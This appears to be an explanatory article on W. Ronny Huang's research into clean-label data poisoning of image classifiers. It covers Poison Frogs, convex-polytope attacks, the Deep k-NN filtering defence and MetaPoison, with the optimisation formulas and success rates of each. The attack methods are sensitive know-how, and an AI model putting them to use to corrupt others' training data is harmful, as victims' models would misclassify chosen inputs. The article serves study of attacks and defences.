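# W. Ronny Huang's research on clean-label data poisoning: Poison Frogs and MetaPoison

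## Before 2018: what data poisoning was, and how Huang came to it

Clean-label data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds slightly altered examples, each still carrying the label a human would give it, and the model trained on them misclassifies one input the attacker has chosen. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) did this with sixty photographs of dogs. They blended a faint copy of one bird photograph into each and adjusted the pixels further, but the pictures still looked like dogs and kept the label "dog". They then retrained an image classifier with the sixty pictures added to its training set. The classifier labelled the bird a dog, although the bird photograph itself had not been altered.

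W. Ronny Huang was joint first author of *Poison Frogs* (2018) with Ali Shafahi. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) extended the attack to networks that the victim trains from scratch.

### From electron guns to training data

Huang trained in electrical engineering before he worked on machine learning and computer security. His 2017 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *All-optical electron acceleration with ultrafast THz pulses*, supervised by Franz Kärtner and Erich Ippen, described an electron gun driven entirely by terahertz radiation, which lies between microwaves and visible light. The gun produced electrons of nearly one kiloelectronvolt. It was meant for imaging, because very short bursts of electrons can capture still images of matter as it moves during a chemical reaction. In *Toward X-ray movies*, an MIT News article about the device,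 Huang, then a student, called it "a tool for the chemists, physicists, and biologists".

By the spring of 2018 Huang was affiliated with the University of Maryland. Tom Goldstein, a Maryland computer scientist, is the last author of both poisoning papers, and he and Huang were still publishing together in 2021. Huang's other work in these years was more commercial. In *DeepErase*, Huang, Qi and colleagues (2019), all affiliated with the accounting and consulting firm Ernst & Young (EY), built a neural network that removes stray ink from scanned forms so that text-recognition software can read them. *MetaPoison*, which appeared six months later, still lists Huang at Maryland, so the two affiliations overlapped at least on paper. He then went to Google. His Google Research staff page, *W. Ronny Huang*, describes him as a research scientist working on speech and language and lists papers from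 2021 and 2022, including one on how language models memorise rare training text.

### How an image classifier learns

The image classifiers Huang attacked are neural networks, which are chains of layers that each use adjustable weights to turn the numbers they receive into new numbers. The network takes an image's pixels as input and outputs a score for every class. During training, it processes a small batch of labelled images, a loss function measures how far its scores are from the labels, and the training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. Nothing in the procedure checks where an image came from, and the final weights depend on the training examples, so anyone who can change the examples can influence the weights.

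The last layer receives a list of numbers from the layer before it and draws flat boundaries between the classes. Those numbers are the image's position in feature space. InceptionV3, a widely used image network, computes 2,048 of them per image. Two photographs of dogs may differ in almost every pixel and still lie close together in feature space, which is why the network can classify dogs it has never processed before. It is also possible for two pictures that look identical to a person to lie far apart in feature space. The poisoning attacks on neural networks described below all depend on this mismatch between how an image looks and where it lies in feature space.

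How much an attacker can do with it depends on which weights the victim trains.

- In **last-layer transfer**, the victim takes a pretrained network, freezes its weights and trains only a new final layer. This is common where data are scarce. If the pretrained network is public, the attacker can download it and compute exactly where every image will lie in feature space.
- In **full fine-tuning**, the victim starts from pretrained weights but retrains all the layers. Feature space itself now shifts during training, and a poison may not stay where the attacker put it.
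- In **training from scratch**, the victim starts all layers from random weights, which the attacker cannot know in advance.

The term "end-to-end training" refers to full fine-tuning in Poison Frogs but to training from scratch in MetaPoison.

Both papers rely heavily on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird, dog and frog, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is only 32 pixels on a side. This small size is useful because researchers have to poison and retrain the network hundreds of times to estimate how often an attack works.

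### What the attacker has to control

Poisoning is one of three attacks that can make a classifier give a wrong answer the attacker has chosen. The three differ in what the attacker must be able to change.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and alters the input given to the trained model, for instance by changing a few pixels of a photograph. By 2018, this was the best-studied of the three types of attack. It fails wherever the attacker has no access to the input. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails but cannot edit them. Similarly, an impostor cannot easily tamper with a face-recognition camera beside a staffed security desk.

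A backdoor attack requires the attacker to alter both the training data and the inputs given to the trained model. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner, to some training images so that the network associates it with a class, and later adds the same trigger to any input they want the network to misclassify. The model works normally on inputs without the trigger.

Huang's papers study targeted poisoning, in which the attacker tampers only with the training data and leaves the target unchanged. In the spam example, the retailer could send suitable emails to people inside the organisation and wait for them to enter the filter's training set. With images, an attacker could post pictures online and wait for a program that collects training data to pick them up. The drawback is that the attacker must use other examples to make the model misjudge an ordinary input.

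Later papers classify these attacks differently. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) calls Huang's kind of attack "triggerless" and defines it by four conditions: the alterations are bounded, there is no trigger in training or in use, the labels are unchanged, and the model's general performance does not suffer. *HalluProbe* (2026) treats clean-label poisoning as a type of backdoor, with a trigger. Readers therefore can no longer tell from the term "clean-label" alone which attack an author means.

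### What researchers knew by early 2018

Most early poisoning research had the blunter aim of making a model worse in general. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked a classifier that is simpler than a neural network and separates two classes with the widest possible margin. They trained it on 100 images of handwritten digits to tell, for example, a 7 from a 1. They then copied an image from one class, gave it the other class's label, and changed its pixels step by step in whatever direction most increased the errors on 500 other images. In the runs they show, adding this single image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent.

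The calculation behind this has two levels, one inside the other. Write *x* for the poison, *y* for its label, *D* for the clean training data and *w* for the model's weights. The attacker looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \; L_{\text{attack}}(\hat{w}(x)), \qquad \hat{w}(x) = \arg\min_{w} \; L_{\text{train}}(D \cup \{(x,y)\};\, w).$$

The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, which produces the weights *ŵ*. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal, measured on those weights. To improve the poison, the attacker must know how the trained weights would change if one pixel of *x* changed. An exact formula for this exists for support vector machines. For a neural network, the same approach requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is about 200 billion entries for a digit classifier with 450,000 weights.

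Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided the matrix. They stopped the victim's training after a fixed number of steps, then traced the poison's effect on the result by running those steps backwards, recomputing the earlier weights instead of storing them. Against a spam filter with ten hidden units, control of 15 percent of the training data raised the error rate to 25 percent. In their one trial on a deeper image network, they added ten poisons to 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the error rate hardly changed. Under the same conditions, the error rate of logistic regression, a much simpler method, rose from 2 to 4.3 percent.

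From this they tentatively concluded that deep networks seem more resilient, "at least in this simple case", and they named the lack of a fuller test as the main limitation of their work. In 2018 Shafahi and colleagues cited the paper in a passage on how catastrophically deep networks fail under poisoning. Huang and colleagues later stated its conclusion more firmly, citing it as finding that neural networks resist poisoning better than other learners. Ten poisons on one small task don't really support either reading, and it seems fairer to call the question open as of early 2018.

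### Why the labels matter

Biggio's group and Muñoz-González's group both let the attacker choose the poison's label. That is a strong assumption for an attack on overall accuracy, and it makes an attack on a single target trivial. The attacker need only add the target itself to the training set with the wrong label, with no optimisation. A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly (the CIFAR-10 classifier in *Poison Frogs* labelled every clean training image correctly), so it will very probably fit the false label too and repeat it when the target appears in use.

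Attackers often cannot choose the labels. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, point to malware detection, where a criminal can get a program into the training set but the engineers decide whether to label it malicious. Human reviewers would also notice a bird labelled "dog", and so might software that searches for doubtful labels. A correct label gets past both, and *HalluProbe* still cites this to explain why such cleaning methods do poorly against clean-label attacks. But keeping the labels correct makes the attacker's job much harder, because the attacker now needs an image that a person will call a dog and that still changes the network's answer about a bird.

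The first demonstration on a neural network came out of research on explaining models. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) wanted to trace a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it. An influence function estimates, without retraining, how the loss on a test image would change if one training image counted for slightly more or had slightly different pixels. An attacker can use this estimate to choose which pixels to change. Koh and Liang note that their attack is mathematically equivalent to Biggio and colleagues' earlier attack on support vector machines, but that the earlier attack required visible changes to the images.

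Koh and Liang froze all but the last layer of InceptionV3 and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then attacked each of the 591 separately by altering one training image too slightly for the eye to notice, without changing its label. This flipped the prediction in 335 cases, or 57 percent. Altering two training images flipped 77 percent, and altering ten flipped all but one.

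The 57 percent became the benchmark for later work, though it is the result for the smallest possible poison budget. The conditions otherwise favoured the attacker. There were only two classes and 1,800 training images, and the feature space stayed fixed because every layer below the last was frozen. Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder as the training set grew. They also observed that their changes to the poisoned images were invisible in the pixels but large in feature space, and suggested that a defender might look for poisons there.

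Suciu and colleagues took on the harder setting in March 2018, weeks before *Poison Frogs*. Suciu and his co-author Tudor Dumitraș, both at Maryland, also co-wrote that paper. Their attack, StingRay, starts with base images that already have the desired label and lie near the target in the network's internal representation, then alters them to bring them closer. They based the limit on these changes on an earlier user study of how much an image can be distorted before people mislabel it. For their attack on an Android malware detector, they tested the labels directly. They built thousands of altered apps from harmless ones and submitted them to VirusTotal, which runs many antivirus programs at once. Of the 11,847 altered apps whose originals still passed as harmless, 89 percent also passed.

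On CIFAR-10, Suciu and colleagues updated all layers of an already trained network, but they also chose what went into its training batches. Each batch held 32 images, of which they tried making 4, 16 or all 32 poisons. Shafahi and colleagues describe this as a requirement that poisons make up at least 12.5 percent of every batch, and call it possibly unrealistic. The criticism is fair in that someone who leaves pictures on the web can't control how the victim groups them. But the 12.5 percent figure is somewhat misleading as a measure of how much poison the attack needed. It was the lowest share Suciu and colleagues tried, not a minimum they established, and they capped each attack at 64 poisons, about a tenth of a percent of the CIFAR-10 training set. The field still lacked a correctly labelled attack that worked on a fully retrained network when the victim mixed the batches.

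## 2018 and 2019: Poison Frogs, and a defence that filters out its poisons

In April 2018 Shafahi and colleagues published an attack that needs no control over the victim's training batches. One poison was enough when the network's early layers stayed frozen, but when the victim retrained every layer, the attack used about fifty and still failed in many trials.

### Making a poison collide with its target

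The attacker picks a target *t*, say a photograph of a fish, and a base image *b*, say a photograph of a dog. The aim is an image that a person will call a dog but that lies next to the fish in feature space. Write *f*(*x*) for the position of an image *x* in feature space. The poison is then

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the image and the target in feature space. The second is the squared pixel-by-pixel distance between the image and the base image, weighted by *β*. If *β* is too large, the dog image stays clean but never gets close to the fish in feature space. If *β* is too small, the collision succeeds but the image may no longer look like a dog.

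Starting from the base image, the attacker repeats two steps:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda \nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1})-f(t)\|^2, \qquad x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1+\lambda\beta}.$$

The gradient step changes every pixel to bring the image closer to the target in feature space, and *λ* is the step size. The other step pulls each pixel part of the way back to its value in the base image. Suppose a pixel is 100 in the base image and the gradient step has raised it to 110. If *λβ* is 0.25, the new value is (110 + 0.25 × 100) / 1.25 = 108, so the pixel keeps four-fifths of the change. Pixels that strongly affect the features are pushed again in every round and settle away from their base values, while the rest drift back.

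In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues ran up to 1,000 rounds, stopping early if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They took this threshold from the smallest distance between any two training images.

### One poison against a frozen network

In last-layer transfer with two classes, the victim learns only a list of weights *w* and a constant *c*, and the model classifies an image *x* as a dog when its score, *w*·*f*(*x*) + *c*, is positive. A model trained on clean data would classify the poison *p* as a fish, because it lies among the fish in feature space. But the poison is labelled "dog", so training rotates the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. The score of the target *t*, a real fish, can differ from the poison's by at most ‖*w*‖ × ‖*f*(*p*) − *f*(*t*)‖, so when the two are very close in feature space, the target tends to cross the boundary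 too. Training doesn't correct this error because the target is not in the training set.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Koh and Liang's dog-and-fish task, again with InceptionV3. For each of 1,099 test images, they built one poison to target it and retrained the last layer. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, compared with 57 percent of Koh and Liang's. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6 percent. Accuracy on the other test images started at 99.5 percent and fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at most, so a victim who watched only overall accuracy would not have noticed the attack. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly in the first pass through the data.

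The task was unusually easy to attack, as Shafahi and colleagues explain. Fitting a training example exactly puts one condition on the weights, and there were 2,048 weights but only 1,801 examples, counting the poison. As long as no images are duplicated, some setting of the weights will therefore fit every example, including a poison labelled as a dog whose features lie among those of the fish. Training found such a setting in every run.

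A victim with more data has no such guarantee. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran feature collision against a pretrained ResNet-18, a common image network, on all of CIFAR-10. The network's last layer has 512 inputs and ten classes, so it has 5,120 weights for 50,000 images. They used 500 poisons per attack and let each pixel change by 8, 16 or 22 of its 255 levels, but the attack succeeded in only 15 to 35 percent of trials. CIFAR-10's small images probably matter too, because they give the attacker fewer pixels to change. The 100 percent figure from the dog-and-fish task therefore doesn't hold for last-layer transfer in general.

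### Fifty poisons against a retrained network

Shafahi and colleagues then tested full fine-tuning, in which the victim retrains every layer, on a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an older image network. The network had already trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 passes, and the victim trained it for ten more at a very low learning rate with the poisons added. The results therefore don't carry over to training from scratch, where feature collision later failed almost entirely.

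A single poison did not work when retraining could change the network's early layers. Poison Frogs illustrates this with an airplane as the target and a frog as the poison. Before retraining, the two overlapped in feature space. Afterwards, the frog was back among the other frogs, the airplane was still among the other airplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved. A feature collision exploits small flaws in how the early layers respond to an image. Retraining corrects those flaws, so the network can fit the poison's label without changing how it classifies the airplane.

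To make the collision harder to undo, Shafahi and colleagues blended the target into each base image before optimising it:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b .$$

They call this watermarking. With *γ* at 0.3, a pixel with the value 100 in the frog and 200 in the airplane becomes 130. The poison contains some of the airplane's actual content, which the early layers cannot filter out without also changing how they represent the airplane. They also made each poison from a different base image, so that no single change to the network would separate all the poisons from the target.

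With 50 poisons, a thousandth of the training set, the attack made the network label a bird as a dog in about 60 percent of trials. Each success rate in this experiment comes from 30 trials, so the true rate here could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. Success rose with the number of poisons and fell when the researchers reduced the watermark to 20 percent opacity. The attack worked more often on unusual targets. Of the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, 70 percent were labelled as frogs after the attack, compared with 53 percent of airplanes chosen at random.

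The attack also worked differently than it had on the frozen network. The last layer's boundary rotated by only a fraction of a degree, but the early layers changed so that the poisons moved back towards their own class in feature space, and the target moved with them.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the attack needs the optimised collision, the watermark and the varied base images. Their evidence is a test on one airplane, in which the attack failed whenever they left out any one of these. This is weak evidence for a general rule, though it fits their explanation of why a single poison fails.

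The watermark also makes the term "clean-label" less apt. Shafahi and colleagues judged that a 30 percent watermark is often hard to recognise in a CIFAR-10 image and that a 50 percent one is noticeable. They acknowledged that the frog images watermarked with airplanes did not always look clean, while the dog images watermarked with birds looked better. They reported no test with human labellers.

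### What the reviewers objected to

All three reviewers of the paper by Shafahi and colleagues for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, found the idea interesting. Their main objections were about how much the attacker has to know and how far the experiments supported the conclusions.

One reviewer thought *Poison Frogs* overlapped heavily with the work of Suciu and colleagues, whose StingRay attack also moves base images towards the target in feature space. The reviewer considered the fixed share of poisons in each batch a flaw in Suciu and colleagues' evaluation, not in their attack, but accepted the points Huang and his co-authors made about this comparison in their reply. The main additions in *Poison Frogs* were a test in which the attacker didn't control the batches and an explanation of why frozen and retrained networks fail differently.

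The same reviewer called the comparison with Koh and Liang misleading. Koh and Liang had capped the change to each pixel, whereas *Poison Frogs* penalised the total change to the image, so its poisons might have been more heavily altered. Shafahi and colleagues answer this well in the published supplement. They repeated the attack with Koh and Liang's cap of 2 levels out of 255 per pixel, and it still succeeded every time.

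Reviewers also complained that the frozen-network test had only two classes. In the supplement, Shafahi and colleagues added a third class of 900 cats and attacked 100 random targets, again succeeding every time. But the third class also added weights to the last layer, bringing the total to 6,144 for about 2,700 examples. This test was therefore, if anything, further inside the range where the network can fit any poison. Another reviewer had asked for evidence that controlled for overfitting. The supplement instead reports a training loss close to zero, which confirms that the network overfitted.

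Two objections remained after the authors' reply. *Poison Frogs* claims that full fine-tuning is much harder to poison than last-layer transfer, but it compares a large network on two classes of photographs with a small network on ten classes of tiny images. The reviewer wanted both kinds of training tested on CIFAR-10 and still found the claim "too speculative". The second objection was that nobody had tested the attack against a defence, or against a victim whose weights the attacker did not know.

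Shafahi and colleagues defended their assumption about the weights by pointing out that many victims build on public pretrained networks. The assumption is reasonable for last-layer transfer, but it narrows the threat. In the University of Maryland's *Poison Frogs! Targeted Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), the research group gives general readers the example of an employee who submits a poisoned photo for a company's face-recognition system. With the method as published, the employee would first have to find out which network the company uses.

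### Surrounding the target

The next attack removed that requirement. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), joint first authors Chen Zhu and Huang and their colleagues assumed that the attacker cannot see the victim's weights or query the model, but can collect similar training data and train surrogate models on it.

Feature collision transfers badly from a surrogate to a victim because each network has its own feature space, so a poison that is close to the target in one may be far from it in another. Colliding with the target in many surrogates at once is so hard that the optimiser tends to add visible features of the target to the poison image. In one example, most of a fish became visible in a picture of a hook.

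Zhu and colleagues therefore stopped requiring each poison to reach the target. Their poisons form the corners of a solid shape in feature space, a convex polytope, with the target inside it. They proved that this is exactly what an attacker needs against a linear last layer. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, then its score is the same weighted average of their scores. With two poisons that score 2 and 1 for "ship" and a target halfway between them, the target scores 1.5, and in general an average of positive scores is positive. Conversely, if the target lies outside the shape, some flat boundary separates it from all the poisons. For *m* surrogates and *k* poisons, the attack minimises

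$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\| f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\, f_i(p_j) \big\|^2}{\| f_i(t) \|^2}, \qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}=1,$$

with a cap on the change to each pixel. The weights *c* may differ between surrogates, so the target can sit in a different part of the shape in each one.

In the experiments, the victim fine-tuned a pretrained network on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned ships, and the target was a frog. The attacker made the poisons using 18 surrogate networks of six designs, randomly switching off some of their units to imitate a larger collection of networks. Zhu and colleagues tried eight victim designs, two of which were not among the surrogates. In last-layer transfer, the polytope attack succeeded in about half the trials or more on most victims, while feature collision did not exceed 50 percent on any.

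The phrase "no knowledge of the victim" needs a qualification, because the surrogates in that main test had trained on the same 48,000 images as the victim's pretrained network. In *Bullseye Polytope*, Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found that the same attack succeeded only 20 to 25 percent of the time when the two training sets did not overlap. They also found that making five poisons took about 17 hours on a graphics processor.

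Zhu and colleagues' results also come close to the controlled comparison that the *Poison Frogs* reviewer had asked for. With the same data and victim designs, the attack that worked about half the time in last-layer transfer almost never worked in full fine-tuning. So retraining the early layers does make poisoning harder. Zhu and colleagues regained much of the lost success by surrounding the target at several depths of the network at once. Success then exceeded 60 percent against victims whose design was among the surrogates, but the attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, whose design differed most from the surrogates' designs.

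### Filtering by the neighbours' labels

Both attacks have to place images labelled "ship" among the frogs in feature space, so a defender can look for such images. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a filter that does this in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Huang, who had also worked on both attacks, was joint first author with Neehar Peri and Neal Gupta.

The defender runs every training image through a network that has not yet trained on the poisons. For each image, the defender finds the *k* nearest other images in feature space, and drops the image if its label is not the most common one among those neighbours. The defender then trains on the remaining images.

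The filter fails if most of a poison's neighbours are other poisons, since these share its label. Peri and colleagues therefore advise making *k* more than twice the number of poisons. With 5 poisons and *k* = 11, at most 4 of a poison's neighbours can be other poisons. If the remaining 7 or more are frogs, they outnumber the poisons and the filter removes the poison. The filter could still fail if the remaining neighbours were split among several classes, but Peri and colleagues found that such neighbourhoods usually held only two classes.

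A defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues suggest setting *k* between one and two times the number of images per class, which covers any attack that poisons less than about half a class. Much larger values reduce accuracy, because the filter then compares each frog with so many images from other classes that it starts removing ordinary frog images.

They tested the filter and several simpler ones on 16 sets of 50 watermarked collision poisons and 102 sets of 5 polytope poisons. One simpler filter drops the images farthest from the centre of their class. Another, a one-class support vector machine, draws a border around each class and drops the images outside it.

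| Filter | Collision poisons caught | Clean images lost | Polytope poisons caught | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class centre | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

None of the attacks succeeded after Deep k-NN filtering. Peri and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from deliberately altered images. It stopped 98.6 percent of the polytope attacks without removing any data, but test accuracy was 85.2 percent, compared with 93.9 percent after Deep k-NN.

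They found that poisons began to get past the filter when the target's class had less than about 70 percent as many images as the other classes, because there were too few frog images to outvote them. Copying the images of small classes until all classes were the same size restored the defence.

Aghakhani and colleagues' attack, Bullseye Polytope, modifies Zhu and colleagues' method by fixing all the weights *c* at 1/*k*, where *k* is again the number of poisons. This puts the target near the middle of the shape rather than just inside its edge. They tested the attack in last-layer transfer with 50 fine-tuning images per class. With five poisons, it succeeded in 42.5 percent of trials with no defence and in none once the filter used ten neighbours. With ten poisons, 31 percent of attacks still succeeded when the filter used eight neighbours, and stopping nearly all of them took about 22.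 These results agree well with the rule of using twice as many neighbours as poisons. But stopping the five-poison attacks meant discarding about 26 images, most of them clean.

The rule fails when poisons outnumber the images in the target's class. With 60 poisoned ships and 50 frogs, for example, a poison can have at most 50 frogs among its neighbours, however many the defender checks, while 59 other poisons share its ship label. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons went undetected in such cases. Peri and colleagues' copying step ought to help, since it would multiply the number of frogs counted, but Aghakhani and colleagues do not describe testing it.

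Copying would not help with a target that belongs to none of the classes. CIFAR-10 has no flower class, so the poisons around a photograph of a flower had few neighbours of any one class to outvote them. When the targets were flowers and the attacker used 25 poisons, 66 percent of attacks still succeeded against a filter that used 50 neighbours.

Later tests confirm that the number of poisons limits Deep k-NN. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, about 70 of the 500 fine-tuning images (14 percent) were poisons, compared with 50 images of the target's class. Of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, 66 percent of the Bullseye attacks still succeeded after Deep k-NN, but only 8 percent of the feature collisions did.

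Han and colleagues had 5,000 images per class and 500 poisons, which is well within the rule. Deep k-NN cut the success of feature collision from 15–35 percent to 0–10 percent, although it caught only about 34 to 115 of the 500 poisons, a far smaller share than the 799 out of 800 in Peri and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that Peri and colleagues tested only sets of poisons that had already worked, and those had watermarks to help them. Many of Han and colleagues' poisons probably never got close to the target, in which case the filter would not have removed them and they would have done the victim little harm.

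Peri and colleagues' filter works because these attacks gather poisons around the target in feature space, and they warned that it may be less effective against an attack that does not. *Witches' Brew* (2020), another paper that Huang co-wrote, introduced one such attack. Its poisons are spread through feature space much like clean images, and a filter that looked for outliers there did little better than chance.

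## 2019 and 2020: MetaPoison and models trained from scratch

Feature collision needs an existing feature space, so an attacker can't use it on a victim who trains from scratch. The attacker has to influence which weights training produces instead. Many settings of a large network's weights fit the training images, and they can produce very different classifications of other images.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, studied these settings for another reason. They wanted to know why networks usually do well on new images when so many settings would fit the training set and fail elsewhere. To find settings that fail, they minimised

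$$\frac{1-\beta}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} -\log p(x,y) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E} -\log\,[1-p(x,y)],$$

where *D* is the training set, *E* is a set of extra images, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second rewards mistakes on the extra images. On photographs of house numbers, the resulting network labelled every training image correctly but only 28.2 percent of test images. The same network scored 97.1 percent after normal training.

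They argue that normal training rarely ends at such weights because the low-loss regions around them have a tiny volume. These regions are only somewhat narrower than those around good weights, but the difference multiplies across every weight. With 270,000 weights, a region 10 percent narrower in every direction has a volume about 12,000 orders of magnitude smaller. For the house numbers, Huang and colleagues estimated that the volumes differed by at least 10,000 orders of magnitude.

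Volume is probably not the whole explanation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used small networks whose weights could take only two values to estimate how well a randomly chosen setting of the weights that fits the training set would do. In one network, the random setting scored 27 percentage points below ordinary training with 30 training images of handwritten digits, and 7 points below with 600.

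MetaPoison also steers a network towards weights that fit the training data but give wrong answers on other data, though its attacker has far less freedom. The house-number experiment changed the loss function to reward wrong answers directly. A MetaPoison attacker can only alter some of the training images, and every image keeps its correct label.

### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and Jonas Geiping were joint first authors of MetaPoison, and their co-author Liam Fowl presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2019. An early version, submitted to the ICLR 2020 conference, succeeded in more than half of attempts, but it altered 3 to 10 percent of the training set and let each pixel change by up to 16 of its 255 levels. The final version often worked when it altered 1 percent of the training set. It halved the limit on pixel changes, although it also allowed a slight shift in colours.

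The attack starts from the same two-level problem that Biggio and colleagues had posed for simpler models, but with a different goal. The attacker looks for a set of poisons *P* that, when added to the clean data *D*, minimises the trained network's adversarial loss, which is low when the network gives the target *t* the attacker's chosen label *a*. Solving this exactly is infeasible because a training run takes about 100,000 steps. To calculate how one pixel affects the final weights, the attacker would have to hold the whole run in memory and trace the effect back through every step, and the gradients would probably vanish or explode over that many steps.

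Huang and colleagues therefore look only two steps ahead. Starting from some weights *w*₀, they compute

$$w_1 = w_0 - \alpha \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\, w_0), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \alpha \nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\, w_1),$$

and then change the poisons in the direction that lowers the adversarial loss at *w*₂:

$$P \leftarrow P - \beta \nabla_P L_{\text{adv}}(t, a;\, w_2).$$

Here *α* is the learning rate and *β* is now the step size for the poisons.

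A model with a single weight illustrates the calculation. Suppose its score is the weight times the brightness of one pixel, the weight starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the score and a label of 1. One training step on a poison of brightness 1 raises the weight to 0.1, or to 0.12 if the attacker brightens the poison to 1.2. A target of brightness 2 then scores 0.24 instead of 0.20, although the attacker has not changed the target. MetaPoison calculates this kind of effect for every pixel of every poison.

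The attacker doesn't know the victim's starting weights or the order of its batches. Huang and colleagues also found that if they trained a network and its poisons together, the poisons became specialised for the last stages of training and no longer worked on a fresh network. Their procedure deals with both problems by using many surrogate models:

1. Train 24 surrogates from different random weights, each to a different stage, so that one has barely started and another has made more than 20 passes through the data.
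2. Copy each surrogate, train the copy for two steps with the poisons included, and measure the adversarial loss on the target.
3. Average the loss over all the surrogates, adjust the poisons to lower it, and cut back any change that exceeds the limits.
4. Train each original surrogate for one more pass on clean images. When a surrogate reaches the final stage, restart it from new random weights.

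They repeat steps 2 to 4 sixty times. In their ablations, the attack failed with only one surrogate, and restarting the surrogates raised success from 51 to 60 percent. Making 500 poisons took about 6 hours on a graphics processor, and making 5,000 took about 8.

MetaPoison computes only two steps ahead in a training run of 100,000 steps. A NeurIPS reviewer asked why looking further ahead did not help, since it should give a better approximation. In the final paper's ablation, one step produced weaker poisons, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve did slightly better. Huang and colleagues say that looking a short way ahead is enough when combined with many surrogates and restarts. This is plausible because the surrogates together cover many stages of training, even though each calculation covers only two steps.

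The effect of the poisons also builds up over a full training run. In a test with poisoned frogs and an airplane as the target, Huang and colleagues used an adversarial loss that falls below zero when the network classifies the airplane as a frog. Sixty rounds of adjusting the poisons lowered the surrogates' average loss only from about 9 to about 4, so two steps of training on the poisons would not normally have changed the predicted label. Victims trained on them for a full run did misclassify the target. The surrogates' loss stopped improving after about 25 rounds, but victims trained on poisons from later rounds kept doing worse on the target for up to 200 rounds, so an attacker can't judge the poisons from the surrogates' loss alone.

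### From fine-tuning to full training

Huang and colleagues first repeated the full fine-tuning experiment from *Poison Frogs*, with the same class pairs and 30 percent watermark. MetaPoison succeeded in every trial with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. The earlier attack had succeeded about 60 percent of the time with 50 poisons.

For training from scratch, Huang and his coauthors dropped the watermark. They made a set of poisons for each of ten targets in each pair of classes and trained six victim models on each set, which gave 60 victims per condition. With 500 poisons, or 1 percent of the training set, the attack succeeded in 40 to 90 percent of trials, depending on the network and the classes, while feature collision never succeeded. A broader test of all the pairs of classes, which used a tenth of the data to save time, suggested that the two main pairs were about average. Trucks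 were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest.

The attack's success rate dropped steeply when the poison budget fell from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Even one altered dog photograph occasionally worked against ResNet-20, a small version of a common image network, but the network might have made some of those errors without the poison. In a separate set of runs, ResNet-20 classified only about 80 percent of test images correctly, with or without poisoned data.

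That accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, partly because Huang and colleagues had switched off data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping and flipping the training images. When they switched it on, which could have spoiled the carefully adjusted pixels, the attack succeeded somewhat less often but still worked. The same was true when they made large changes to the learning rate and batch size. They tested each setting with 24 victims for each of eight birds, so this is fairly solid evidence that the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's exact training settings.

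The network's design mattered more. Poisons made on ResNet-20 worked well against VGG13, an older design, but those made on VGG13 worked much less well against ResNet-20. Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this is because VGG13 lacks batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passed between layers and may keep the poisons from becoming too specialised.

The poisons also behave differently from those made by feature collision. In the fine-tuning experiment, they did not overlap the target in feature space or even lie among other images of the target's class. In one successful attack on a network trained from scratch, the poisoned images lay near the target's class in the early layers and joined their own class only in the last layer, and the target moved with them. Huang and colleagues think the poisons share enough features with the target that the network can't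 separate the two, but they say the mechanism remains unclear.

### Google's training service, and other goals

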